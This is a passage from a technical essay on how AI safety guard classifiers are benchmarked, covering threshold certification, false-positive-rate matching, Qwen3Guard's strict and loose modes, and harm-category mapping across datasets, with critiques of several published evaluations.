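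The paper kept its thresholds fixed in every draw, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty from setting them. To include it, a researcher would also resample the threshold-setting data and choose each threshold again in every draw.

### Certifying a threshold

Some methods choose a threshold that very probably keeps the true error rate under a limit. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, use one called Learn Then Test. Applied to the FPR, it works as follows. The researcher lists candidate thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, and counts the false alarms K that each one produces among N harmless items. For each candidate, the researcher calculates the chance of seeing K or fewer false alarms if the true FPR were exactly at the limit α:

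p = sum over j from 0 to K of C(N, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(N − j)

If p is at most 0.05, the threshold passes and the researcher moves to the next one. The procedure stops at the first failure and returns the loosest threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed, the overall risk of wrongly certifying a threshold stays at or below 5% even when the researcher tests many candidates.

With 800 harmless items and a limit of 1%, eight false alarms give a p-value of 0.59, so the ordinary matched threshold is far from certifiable. The loosest certifiable threshold allows three false alarms. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes an equivalent test, which compares the limit with the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate still consistent with the observed errors. It also shows how to calculate the chance of certification before collecting any data. If a threshold's true FPR is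 0.5%, the chance of certifying that it is below 1% is only 43% with 800 harmless items and about 79% with 2,000.

Messoudi and Mansar tested 47 combinations of model and dataset at six limits. They limited a different error rate, which for moderation is the share of allowed items that are harmful. When they chose the best-looking threshold that met the limit on the threshold-setting data, the rate on the test data exceeded the limit in 51.7% of the settings they could evaluate. This is roughly what we would expect, since a threshold that only just meets a limit on one sample is about as likely as not to exceed it on the next. With Learn Then Test, the figure was 7.8%, but 129 of the 282 settings got no certificate. At the strictest limit, 5%, only 10 of 47 got one.

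Their certificates also depend on prevalence. Four of the six datasets are for moderation and safety, and 44% to 67% of their test items are harmful, so the certified rate wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic. A certified FPR would still apply, provided the harmless test items resemble the harmless traffic.

A researcher comparing how much two guards catch at an FPR of roughly 1% can use the ordinary threshold, without a certificate, and report a confidence interval for the difference. A developer needs a certificate when promising customers an FPR below 1%.

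### The Gate AI report

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate Gate, their own detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). They criticize published evaluations for tuning thresholds separately on each dataset and not disclosing operating points. Their method is better than most in both respects, but several of their choices favor Gate.

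The evaluation of Gate used a single threshold for all 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks. At the main setting, F1 is 97.4% and the pooled FPR is 1.0%. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 98.7% and the FPR is 4.2%. Publishing both pairs is good practice because readers can see that the higher F1 comes with about four times as many false positives.

The looser setting has the higher F1 because attacks are common in the data. The report gives an F1 of 0.844 for flagging everything, which implies that 73% of the items are attacks. If only 1% were attacks, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.65 at the main setting and 0.32 at the looser one.

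Using a single threshold prevents Gate from being tuned separately for each benchmark, but it doesn't match Gate's FPR to its rivals' FPRs, which vary. Goehausen and Sousa therefore add comparisons in which they retune Gate to a rival's published FPR on the same dataset. This is the right idea, but they choose Gate's threshold using the same rows they then score, and they leave the rivals' published results unchanged. They admit that this is "double-dipping" and that it slightly overstates Gate's F1.

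"Slightly" may be an understatement on small datasets. On BIPIA, which has 125 rows, Gate's F1 at the main setting is 80.2%, below the self-reported 88.0% of its rival JavelinGuard Sharanga. When Gate is retuned to the rival's FPR of 0.0%, its F1 rises to 91.9%. The retuned threshold only has to be above the score of the highest-scoring harmless row in the test. Even if all 125 rows were harmless, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true FPR of 2.4%. The rival's 0.0% is just as uncertain, but its threshold may not have been chosen using these rows, as Gate's was.

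The rule for displaying matched results is a more serious problem. For each dataset, Goehausen and Sousa go down the list of rivals from best to worst, leaving out Lakera Guard, a commercial detector with its own column. They show a matched result for the first rival where retuning Gate to the rival's published FPR improves Gate's score. If there is no such rival, they show nothing. The matched results in this column can therefore only make Gate look better. On the deepset dataset, the best rival scores 88.0%, but the matched line compares Gate with Vigil, a much weaker one, and shows a 30-point lead. A fair table would include every rival with a published FPR, whether Gate's score rose or fell.

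The Lakera column doesn't have this filter, but only two of its seven comparisons are at a matched FPR. In those two, Gate leads by 6.4 points on deepset and by 3.0 on ILION-Bench. Two others use all-harmless datasets, where the measure is the FPR itself, so the report compares the systems at their own settings. This shows which system is more lenient on those datasets, but not what each would miss. For the other three, Lakera's FPR is unpublished, and Goehausen and Sousa set Gate to 1% as a stand-in. Gate had an easier task if Lakera's real FPR was lower than that, and a harder one if it was higher. These three include Gate's largest lead in the column, 99.5% against 69.3%. The report clearly labels all five exceptions, but they shouldn't count as matched results.

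Some of the report's intervals are also too narrow. On ILION-Bench, Goehausen and Sousa compare Gate's F1 of 0.845 on 400 rows with Lakera's 0.809 on 380. They draw subsamples of 380 from Gate's 400 results and get an interval of 0.837 to 0.854. The width suggests that they drew without replacement, so each subsample contained 95% of the same 400 rows. An ordinary bootstrap would probably give an interval about four times as wide, with Lakera's score near its lower edge.

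Finally, Gate's scores come from cross-validation, so its training data included other items from every benchmark in the main results. This gave it an advantage over systems without such training, and no choice of threshold can correct for that.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

The arithmetic above assumes that the threshold-setting items and the test items come from the same source. When they don't, the error can be much larger than sampling error. Xiao set a threshold for DonkeyRail that raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies, which would normally imply an FPR below about 1.6%. On new request templates and record formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies (8%) from one chat model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another.

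Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. MTK's FPR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave lower FPRs, so the small sample doesn't explain the increase.

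This can ruin a matched comparison, because the detectors' FPRs can change by different amounts. On the chat model Mistral, thresholds set for a 5% FPR on Dolly gave FPRs on ToxicChat of 30.4% for GradSafe, 27.2% for MTK and 2.6% for HiddenDetect. Differences in their catch rates at those thresholds would again mostly reflect differences in strictness.

Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered the catch rate. On Llama 2, the average catch rate across the 12 attack families fell from 96.5% with the Dolly threshold to 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold. A paper that used Dolly for both the threshold and the harmless test items could have reported 96.5% as TPR at 5% FPR, which would have been accurate for Dolly.

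A system's ranking of items often transfers to a new domain better than its threshold does. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a detector that uses a chat model's activations to tell whether the model is complying with a request. Across 380 pairs of domains, AUROC in the new domain was nearly as high as in the original one. A threshold set for 5% FPR in one domain had a median FPR of 7% in another, but in the worst 5% of pairs the FPR was at least 26%.

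When thresholds transfer poorly, splitting each test dataset at random is better than setting thresholds on the same items used for testing. The threshold is set on one half of the harmless items and tested on the other half. Swapping the halves and averaging the results uses all the data.

### Rewording the prompt

A threshold is also specific to the prompt. Many guards are general-purpose models given an instruction such as "classify this as safe or unsafe", and a developer may reword it without thinking of this as a change to the classifier. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* tested 15 wordings of the same instruction on seven models that read both images and text, keeping the task, the labels and the position of the answer the same. A typical item's unsafe score had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings, depending on the model and benchmark. With that much variation, a threshold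 of 0.7 might flag an item under one wording and pass it under another.

The paper also cites Hu's *Safety-Flag*, where paraphrasing the moderation policy changed false alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points. Researchers should therefore fix each system's prompt before setting its threshold. If they want to try several prompts, they should try the same number for every system and choose among them using the threshold-setting data.

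Averaging over many wordings gives steadier scores, but a threshold chosen on one dataset can still give a different FPR on another. With the averaged score, all seven models had an FPR of 5.0% on the UnsafeBench training data. At the same thresholds on HoliSafe-Bench, their FPRs ranged from 2.6% to 27.0%.

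## A third label between safe and unsafe

Some guards give borderline text its own label, between safe and unsafe. Anyone who scores such a guard against safe/unsafe test labels has to count the middle label as one or the other, and that choice works like a choice of threshold. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025. Its published average on English prompts uses whichever choice did better on each benchmark, so it is higher than the guard's average with either choice fixed. The published average puts Qwen3Guard three points ahead of a rival, but it falls slightly behind that rival when either choice is used throughout.

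### What "controversial" means

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls content unsafe if it would be considered harmful in most scenarios, and safe if it would be considered harmless in most. Its third label, controversial, covers content "whose harmfulness may be context-dependent or subject to disagreement across different applications". Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

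The Qwen team had few controversial examples to train on, so it generated the label from its safe/unsafe data. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples so that one model flagged borderline items more readily. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team labelled an item controversial if the two models disagreed. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped correct labelling errors.

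The training label therefore records a disagreement between two classifiers of different strictness, which is not quite what the definition describes. The label and the definition will often agree, since a prompt that policies treat differently is likely to fall near a classifier's boundary. But a prompt can also fall there because it is vague or hard to read, and then choosing a policy wouldn't settle how to classify it.

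### Two operating points from three labels

Suppose a three-label guard gives these results on 1,000 invented items:

| | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (200) | 130 | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless (800) | 16 | 64 | 720 |

In loose mode, the guard flags only the first column, for a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 2%. Strict mode also flags the second column, which raises the TPR to 85% and the FPR to 10%. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, so neither rate can be lower in strict mode.

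Switching from loose to strict mode can raise or lower F1. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of harmful items and total flags. If a share p of the n controversial items is harmful, flagging them all adds 2pn to the numerator and n to the denominator, so F1 rises exactly when p is more than half the loose-mode F1. Here 40 of the 104 controversial items (38.5%) are harmful and half the loose-mode F1 is 37.6%, so strict mode has a slightly higher F1 (0.756 against 0.751).

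The better mode on a benchmark thus depends on the share of controversial items that its annotators marked as harmful. A stricter annotation policy raises that share, but so does a higher prevalence. If the annotation policy and the example guard's TPR and FPR stay the same and half the items are harmful, strict mode has an F1 of 0.87 and loose mode 0.78. If only 5% are harmful, strict mode has 0.45 and loose mode 0.64. Averaged over these two test sets, F1 is 0.66 for strict mode, 0.71 for loose mode, and 0.76 when the better mode is chosen for each set. A rival with one setting can't choose a mode for each set.

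### An average above both modes

These are the F1 scores on English prompts for the largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, and for two rivals that the Qwen team tested at one setting each:

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | Used in published average | PolyGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | loose | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | loose | 74.1 | 72.1 |
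| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | strict | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | strict | 86.3 | 80.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | strict | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | strict | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | strict | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 85.8 |

The published average is 90.0, three points above PolyGuard's. Recomputing from the same table gives averages of 86.2 for strict mode alone and 86.3 for loose mode alone, both slightly below PolyGuard's and slightly above WildGuard's. Although their averages are nearly equal, loose mode scores more than 12 points higher than strict mode on both ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and 15 points lower on Aegis.

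The selection matters even more for the smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its published average of 88.1 is higher than those of PolyGuard and WildGuard, which are more than ten times larger. With a single mode used throughout, its average falls below both of theirs, to 84.7 in strict mode and 84.6 in loose mode. Either mode still beats several other large guards, including Llama Guard 3 at 79.4, so the model is impressive for its size, but less so than it appears from the published average.

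The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for both modes and notes under the table that the average uses the better one. A reader who sees only the bar chart of averages on the first page would miss that note.

On English responses, Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, so the choice of mode hardly matters. The published figure is 83.9. All three scores are higher than the 79.9 of WildGuard, the best rival.

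On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 40 languages, strict mode scored higher than loose mode in every language group, so the published 85.0 is the strict-mode average. Loose mode averages about 49. The published score isn't inflated, but a developer who chose loose mode for its ToxicChat score would get a much weaker guard on this kind of text.

### The case for switching modes

The Qwen team argues in its defence that benchmarks follow different policies, so no single setting can suit them all. Some annotators label borderline prompts as safe because they assume the chat model will answer them safely, while others want such prompts blocked before the model sees them. On this view, WildGuard is an example of the problem, since it matches the Aegis labels well but is too strict for OpenAI Moderation. A guard with a middle label can follow either policy. The team also finds that policies differ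 less on responses than on prompts, which is consistent with the small gap between modes on responses.

The paper's ablation compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter model trained with and without the controversial label, before the final correction of the training labels. The averages below come from the paper's scores for each benchmark.

| Training | Prompts, average F1 | Responses, average F1 |
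|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| With the label, strict mode | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| With the label, loose mode | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| With the label, better mode on each benchmark | 89.4 | 83.4 |

On prompts, neither mode alone beats the model trained without the third label, so the whole gain comes from switching between modes. On responses, strict mode is about a point better than that model, so training with three labels may have a small real benefit.

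The ablation also lacks a control. The three-label model had two settings and was scored on the better one for each benchmark, while the two-label model had only one. A fair test would also run the two-label model at a low and a high threshold and take the better result on each benchmark. That might recover most of the 3.6 points. The Aegis classifiers, trained from one guard under two readings of an ambiguous label, suggest that the threshold alone can account for much of such a difference.

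The policy defence is still reasonable for deployment, where an operator knows whether its service should let borderline prompts through and can pick the mode to match. But in a benchmark, the researcher has to pick the mode before seeing the scores, using either the annotation guidelines or separate threshold-setting data. A simple rule of loose mode for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and strict mode for everything else gives exactly 90.0. If the team had fixed that rule in advance, 90.0 would be a fair result for a guard whose operator adapts it to each policy. Comparing the averages fairly would then require adapting the thresholds of PolyGuard and WildGuard in the same way.

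Some of the report's choices between strict and loose mode can't be explained by the annotators' labelling policy. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain only harmful items, so strict mode can't do worse than loose mode on them under any policy. On the multilingual PolyGuard responses, the team chose the better-scoring mode separately for each language. For the 8B model, it used strict mode for Japanese and Korean and loose mode for the other languages listed individually. The benchmark derives from translations of one English dataset, so its labelling policy should be the same in every language. The team was therefore selecting by score, though this changes the average by only about 0.1 points.

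Anyone who uses the guard outside a benchmark has to choose a mode. For example, when the Qwen team used its 4B guard to supply a training reward for a chat model, one of its two reward schemes used strict mode, counting controversial responses as not safe.

### One guard, several ranks

Later papers often list the modes as two separate systems. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that scores risk from 0 to 100 and compares it with others on public benchmarks. In that comparison, Qwen3Guard 8B averages 79.71 on prompts in strict mode and 84.02 in loose mode. On responses the two modes are nearly equal, at 87.39 and 87.59. Wang and Li also give each mode its own row, as does *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper from another Alibaba team on a guard that can explain its verdicts.

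With separate rows, anyone can calculate what the better-mode average would have been. The table gives that average for English prompts in all four papers, each of which uses its own set of benchmarks.

| Paper | Strict | Loose | Better mode on each benchmark | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | PolyGuard, 87.0 |
| Wang and Li | 83.9 | 84.3 | 88.3 | OpenGuardrails, 87.1 |
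| Ding and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.0 | 85.7 | BingoGuard, 84.4 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | 77.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | YuFeng-XGuard, 82.8 |

Qwen3Guard comes first in none of these comparisons when it uses one mode throughout, but in three when it uses the better mode for each benchmark. In Ding and colleagues' table, the same model would rank fifth of six systems in strict mode, third in loose mode, and first with switching.

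Even with separate rows, the comparison is uneven, because Ding and colleagues tuned FlexGuard's threshold on validation data wherever a benchmark had some, while Qwen3Guard kept its two fixed modes. Their printed averages also contain errors. FlexGuard's five prompt scores average 84.16, not 84.02, and its six response scores average 87.62, not 88.32. The corrected response average is almost equal to Qwen3Guard's in loose mode.

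Strict and loose modes can also have almost equal averages on one type of data and very different averages on another. *YuFeng-XGuard* finds the two modes within half a point of each other on English prompts, but on multilingual prompts strict mode scores 85.7 and loose mode 65.8. On multilingual responses, loose mode scores higher, at 82.6 compared with 78.5 for strict mode.

### Reporting both modes or fixing one

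If the guard returns only labels, reporting both modes is the most informative option. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) do this in *SalamahBench*, where they use Qwen3Guard to judge how Arabic chat models respond to harmful prompts. It flags 19.8% of Karnak 1's responses in strict mode and 9.1% in loose mode, compared with 4.4% and 1.5% for ALLaM 2. Karnak's rate is therefore 4.5 times ALLaM's in strict mode and about six times in loose mode. For the three Arabic models in the main comparison, more than half of the responses flagged in strict mode are only controversial, so a single rate would be hard to interpret if a paper didn't name the mode.

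Fixing one mode in advance gives a single number and prevents choosing between modes afterward. Abdelnasser and colleagues used strict mode for their main analyses and checked it against 1,440 human-labeled responses, where it matched the human labels 84.7% of the time. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks responses sentence by sentence and has a middle label called "uncertain". The paper mainly counts "uncertain" as unsafe, because the aim is to intervene early, but it also describes a loose alternative for users who want fewer false alarms.

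*Safety Reconstructed* also runs Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. Testing a guard in one fixed mode fairly shows how it performs as shipped, but it can put the guard at a disadvantage on benchmarks that follow a different policy. It also doesn't match the guard's strictness to that of a competing system whose threshold the researchers have tuned.

### Dropping the middle items

A researcher could also leave out every item that the guard calls controversial. In the invented example, this removes 104 items and leaves 160 harmful and 736 harmless ones. The guard then catches 130 of the 160, or 81%, at an FPR of 2.2%. The catch rate is nearly as high as in strict mode and the FPR is nearly as low as in loose mode, because the items that were hardest for the guard are no longer scored. Researchers who drop items this way have to report how many they dropped and let competing systems abstain too.

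Dropping items that the dataset's annotators called controversial is much less of a problem, because the same items are removed for every guard. *Safety Reconstructed* does this with PHTest, keeping only the prompts that annotators marked as harmless. This makes the false alarm rates easier to trust, but they cover only clear cases.

### A score of 0.5, and output that nobody can read

Software often requires a numeric score instead of a label. Mozilla's any-guardrail, a library that gives different guards a common interface, converts Qwen3Guard's labels to 0.0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 1.0 for unsafe, according to its *Qwen3Guard* page. The library uses strict mode by default.

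The 0.5 only puts the labels in order. Any other value between 0 and 1 would give the same ROC curve, with the same two operating points. It should not be read as a 50% chance of harm. In the invented example, 38% of the controversial items are harmful, and with the same guard at a prevalence of 5%, about 12% would be. The value is also the most common threshold. Code that flags scores of at least 0.5 puts the guard in strict mode, and code that flags only scores above 0.5 puts it in loose mode, possibly without the developer noticing.

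Mozilla's library also has a rule for a fourth outcome, in which the guard's output contains no recognisable label. The library counts this as a failed check and treats the text as unsafe. That is a cautious choice for a product, but in a comparison it adds to both the TPR and the FPR, and no threshold can remove the extra false alarms. If 2% of harmless items produced unreadable output, the guard could never meet an FPR limit of 1%. *SentGuard* instead searches the first line of an unreadable answer for a keyword. Papers should report which rule they use and how often it applied.

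Mozilla's results show why every figure should be reported with its mode. According to the documentation, Qwen3Guard wrongly flags 12.8% of harmless prompts on XSTest and 81.4% on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The documentation doesn't specify the mode. Strict is the default, but the model's listed F1 on the OpenAI Moderation dataset (0.80) is closer to the Qwen team's figure for its smallest model in loose mode (0.78) than in strict mode (0.67). Mozilla may have used loose mode, but a different version of the dataset could also explain the score.

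### Using the probabilities behind the label

Wang and Li object to the "controversial" label. They say it groups uncertain cases together, so an operator must accept or reject them all and cannot tune the guard continuously or set a different policy for each kind of harm. They add that the label creates work for human reviewers.

The objection holds for Qwen3Guard's text labels, whose two modes give only two operating points, but the model itself allows others. It names a category of harm along with its verdict, so an operator could treat controversial items as unsafe for self-harm and as safe for politics. Later papers have also used its token probabilities as scores. *Safety Reconstructed* ranked items by these probabilities in strict mode, and the 8B model had the highest average AUPRC of 13 guards, at 0.941, but came fourth on F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The probabilities order items well,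 and a different threshold would probably suit some of these benchmarks better.

Token probabilities don't remove the need for a label mapping, because there are several ways to turn three of them into one score. Consider two invented items:

| Score | Item 1: safe 10%, controversial 85%, unsafe 5% | Item 2: safe 40%, controversial 5%, unsafe 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: controversial + unsafe | 0.90 | 0.60 |
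| Loose: unsafe only | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Half of controversial + unsafe | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe / (unsafe + safe) | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The strict score ranks the first item as riskier, and the other three scores rank the second as riskier. Matching the false positive rate can't change this, because it moves the threshold without reordering the items. Pramod and colleagues used the third formula in their monitoring benchmark. Ding and colleagues used the fourth, which leaves out the probability of "controversial".

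Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the gain from a continuous threshold can be small. On FlexBench, their benchmark with three levels of strictness, they tuned a threshold for Qwen3Guard at each level on validation data. With these thresholds, the model's average F1 on prompts was 75.1, against 73.6 for the better of the two fixed modes at each level. On responses it averaged 76.6, below the 77.8 from using loose mode at every level. This may be partly because the formula leaves out the controversial token and partly because the thresholds fitted the validation data better than the test data.

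### Matching a rival to each mode

When a guard returns only labels, a researcher can still match strictness by adjusting the other system's threshold. The researcher first runs the three-label guard on harmless threshold-setting items and counts how many it labels unsafe, and how many it labels either unsafe or controversial. Dividing each count by the number of items gives the FPR of each mode. The researcher then sets the other system's threshold to match each FPR in turn on the same items, and compares the two systems' TPRs on the test items.

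Suppose the threshold-setting data has 800 harmless items, and the three-label guard makes 16 false alarms on them in loose mode (an FPR of 2%) and 80 in strict mode (10%). Setting the rival's thresholds just above its 17th-highest and 81st-highest scores on those items gives it the same FPRs. If the guard then catches 65% of harmful test items in loose mode and 85% in strict mode, while the rival catches 60% and 88% at the matching thresholds, the guard is better at 2% and worse at 10%. Testing only strict mode would miss the guard's advantage at the lower FPR.

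This comparison does not cover an FPR of 1%, because the three labels cannot produce that rate. At 5%, the rival can be set to a matching threshold, while the three-label guard could reach that rate only by flagging a random subset of the items it labels controversial.

Published F1 scores are not enough for any of this, even if the reader knows the prevalence π. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives:

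FPR = π / (1 − π) × (2 × TPR / F1 − 1 − TPR)

An F1 score alone doesn't determine both a guard's recall and its false positive rate (FPR). If 10% of the items are harmful, an F1 of 0.69 fits a guard that catches 95% of them with an FPR of 8.9%, or one that catches 70% with an FPR of 3.7%. A rival matched to the first FPR would have more than twice the FPR of one matched to the second.

Precision and recall together do determine the FPR once the prevalence is known:

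FPR = π / (1 − π) × TPR × (1 − precision) / precision

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* plots precision and recall for four of its 14 English benchmarks, so a reader could estimate operating points for those. It gives only F1 for the other ten. If it reported how many harmful and how many harmless items received each of the three labels on each benchmark, anyone could calculate both operating points and match a rival system to them.

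## Mapping categories and severity levels

Matching the false positive rate makes a comparison fair only if the systems are meant to detect the same harms. Each guard and each test set has its own harm categories and rules for what counts as a violation, so researchers must map one set of categories to another before counting errors. The mapping can change which guard ranks first, and adjusting the thresholds afterward can't undo that effect.

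### Three kinds of mismatch

A guard may lack a category altogether. Perspective API, a Google service that detects toxic comments, has no category for self-harm. Suppose a tenth of the harmful items in a test concern self-harm, and a guard scores them no higher than ordinary text. At an FPR of 1%, it catches about 1% of those items, so its overall TPR can't be much above 90%. To catch the rest, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the guard flagged most ordinary text too.

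Two systems may also share a category but define it more or less strictly. Under the original Llama Guard guidelines, when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, even a supportive reply is inappropriate if it doesn't link to health resources. Qwen3Guard's self-harm category covers only content that advocates or encourages self-harm or explains methods, so a supportive reply without a link would be safe. Qwen3Guard is stricter on sexual content, where it covers any sexual reference to individuals, while Llama Guard covers explicit statements and encouragement to engage in sex acts. Changing a threshold would fix the mismatch if one guard were stricter by the same amount in every category. Here, lowering Qwen3Guard's threshold to match Llama Guard on self-harm would widen the gap on sexual content.

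Finally, the test label may describe a different piece of text from the one the guard judges. The Aegis annotators labelled whole dialogues, so a refusal of a harmful request could be part of an "unsafe" item. For *AEGIS2.0*, the successor to the Aegis dataset, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had three language models vote on whether the response in each unsafe dialogue was itself harmful, and trained a guard on the resulting labels. When they trained the guard on the dialogue labels instead, its F1 on responses fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on WildGuardTest and from 0.79 to 0.52 on XSTest. Its F1 on prompts changed by at most three points.

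A guard trained that way scores a response mostly by its prompt. It gives similar scores to a refusal and a full answer to the same request, so no threshold separates them. A test can reveal this only if it includes both refusals and compliant answers to harmful requests. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a dataset that includes both refusals and compliant answers for harmful and harmless requests.

### Scoring a guard on someone else's categories

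An invented test set has 20 requests for illegal weapons, 180 other harmful items and 800 harmless ones. A guard flags 16 of the weapons requests, 150 of the other harmful items and 40 of the harmless ones. Inan and colleagues used three techniques for scoring guards whose categories differ from those of the test set, and each gives a different result for these flags.

The simplest is to take the guard's highest score in any category as its overall score:

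overall score = max(score for category 1, ..., score for category n)

If the overall score is the highest category score, an item that scores 0.10 for hate, 0.62 for violence and 0.03 for sexual content gets 0.62. This method ignores which category produced the flag, so a weapons request that the guard flags as violence still counts as caught.

To measure how well the guard detects weapons requests, the researcher can test that category against everything else. Only the 20 weapons requests then count as harmful, and the other 180 harmful items count as harmless for this test. If the guard accepts instructions, the researcher tells it to flag only weapons requests.

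The remaining technique tests the category against harmless items only, which means leaving the other 180 harmful items out.

| Technique | Counted as harmful | Counted as harmless | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score over all categories | 200 | 800 | 83% | 5% | 81% |
| Weapons against everything else | 20 | 980 | 80% | 19% | 8% |
| Weapons against harmless items only | 20 | 800 | 80% | 5% | 29% |

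The 180 omitted items are hard negatives, items that are easy to confuse with the target category. Inan and colleagues warn that leaving them out can produce optimistic results. Without them, a guard that flagged anything unpleasant could do well on every category even if it couldn't tell weapons from insults.

The Llama Guard paper used this easier technique for OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API because their categories had no clear match in Llama Guard's. It tested Llama Guard on each category against all other prompts. This favored the two services, but Llama Guard still scored much higher on its own test set. Its AUPRC on weapons prompts was 0.798, against 0.035 for OpenAI and 0.054 for Perspective. On controlled substances it was 0.944, against 0.085 for OpenAI and 0.110 for Perspective.

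These gaps arise mostly because neither service has a category for weapons or drugs. By the paper's category counts, about 2% of the prompts that remain in the easier weapons test are weapons requests, and about 7% in the substances test concern controlled substances. Random scores would therefore have AUPRCs of about 0.02 and 0.07, and both services did little better. On OpenAI's own dataset, whose categories match its service, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard (0.856 against 0.847).

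Taking the highest score also makes a guard with more categories stricter. If each category wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items independently, a guard with four categories would flag 3.9% of them and a guard with 13 would flag 12.2%. Researchers can correct for this by setting the threshold on the combined score.

### Mapping the test labels

The correct answers in a test set often need mapping as well. Ghosh and colleagues introduced the label "Needs Caution" in the first Aegis dataset so that annotators wouldn't have to call ambiguous text unsafe. Of the 1,199 test items, 148 have this label, 639 are labeled unsafe, and 412 are labeled safe. Researchers have handled the 148 "Needs Caution" items in three ways.

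*Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) reports that evaluations on Aegis always count ambiguous items, labeled "Needs Caution", as unsafe, but it drops these items when testing its own small classifier. *AEGIS2.0* counts them as safe in all its experiments, and also groups "Needs Caution" with "Safe" when matching its categories to those in OpenAI's dataset. It says it has the label because the right treatment depends on the product, since users of a gaming chatbot would tolerate more dark humor than business users.

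Two hypothetical guards show how much the choice matters. Both catch 85% of the unsafe items and flag 10% of the safe ones, but the strict guard flags 80% of the ambiguous items and the lenient one flags 20%.

| Treatment of the 148 items | Share of test set harmful | F1, strict guard | F1, lenient guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 65.6% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Safe | 53.3% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Dropped | 60.8% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

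Depending on the mapping, either guard can score better, or they can tie. Matching the false positive rate doesn't remove this dependence, because the mapping determines which items count as harmless. If the ambiguous items count as safe, the strict guard's false positive rate rises from 10% to 28.5%, even though its verdicts don't change.

In the invented example, dropping the ambiguous items gives both guards their best or nearly best score and adds seven points to the lenient guard's F1. Zheng and colleagues also dropped ambiguous items, removed duplicates and merged the annotators' labels, which left 1,037 test items, 61% of them harmful. Their classifier's F1 was 0.89, which they compared with published scores on the original test set, including 0.85 for Nvidia's Defensive guard. The easier test could account for the whole four-point lead. A tie would still be a good result, because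 the classifier has only 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the Defensive guard.

The same choice affects the larger *AEGIS2.0* dataset. By majority vote, its human annotators labeled 15,012 examples unsafe, 10,196 safe and 3,840 "Needs Caution", so the harmful share is 52% if "Needs Caution" counts as safe and 65% if it counts as harmful.

A generous category mapping can also inflate a guard's accuracy at naming the type of harm. Ghosh and colleagues accepted more than one of their own categories as correct for six of the eight harm categories in OpenAI's dataset. They accepted "Profanity" for four of them (sexual content, hate, harassment and graphic violence). Their guard's 92% accuracy on that dataset partly reflects this leniency.

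### A political test that most guards fail

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes an in-house Chinese test on politically sensitive topics, where coverage has a very large effect on scores. The test has 1,412 prompts, of which 862 are harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode and 72.3 in loose mode, compared with 48.3 for PolyGuard, 19.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 5.7 for Nvidia's NemoGuard. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 75.8, which is higher than all of these scores except Qwen3Guard's in strict mode.

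An F1 of 5.7 on this test means that NemoGuard caught only 3% to 5% of the harmful prompts, whatever its false alarm rate. Language is part of the reason, since NemoGuard scores 21 to 25 points lower on the Chinese translations of ToxicChat and WildGuardTest than on the English originals. But it scores 51.0 and 60.7 on those translations, so weak Chinese alone can't explain a score near zero.

The remaining gap is probably a difference in policy. Qwen defines its political category as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The *AEGIS2.0* taxonomy, on which Nvidia based NemoGuard, has a category called "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". The two categories appear to match but evidently differ in practice, and a researcher who aligned categories by name would have missed the difference.

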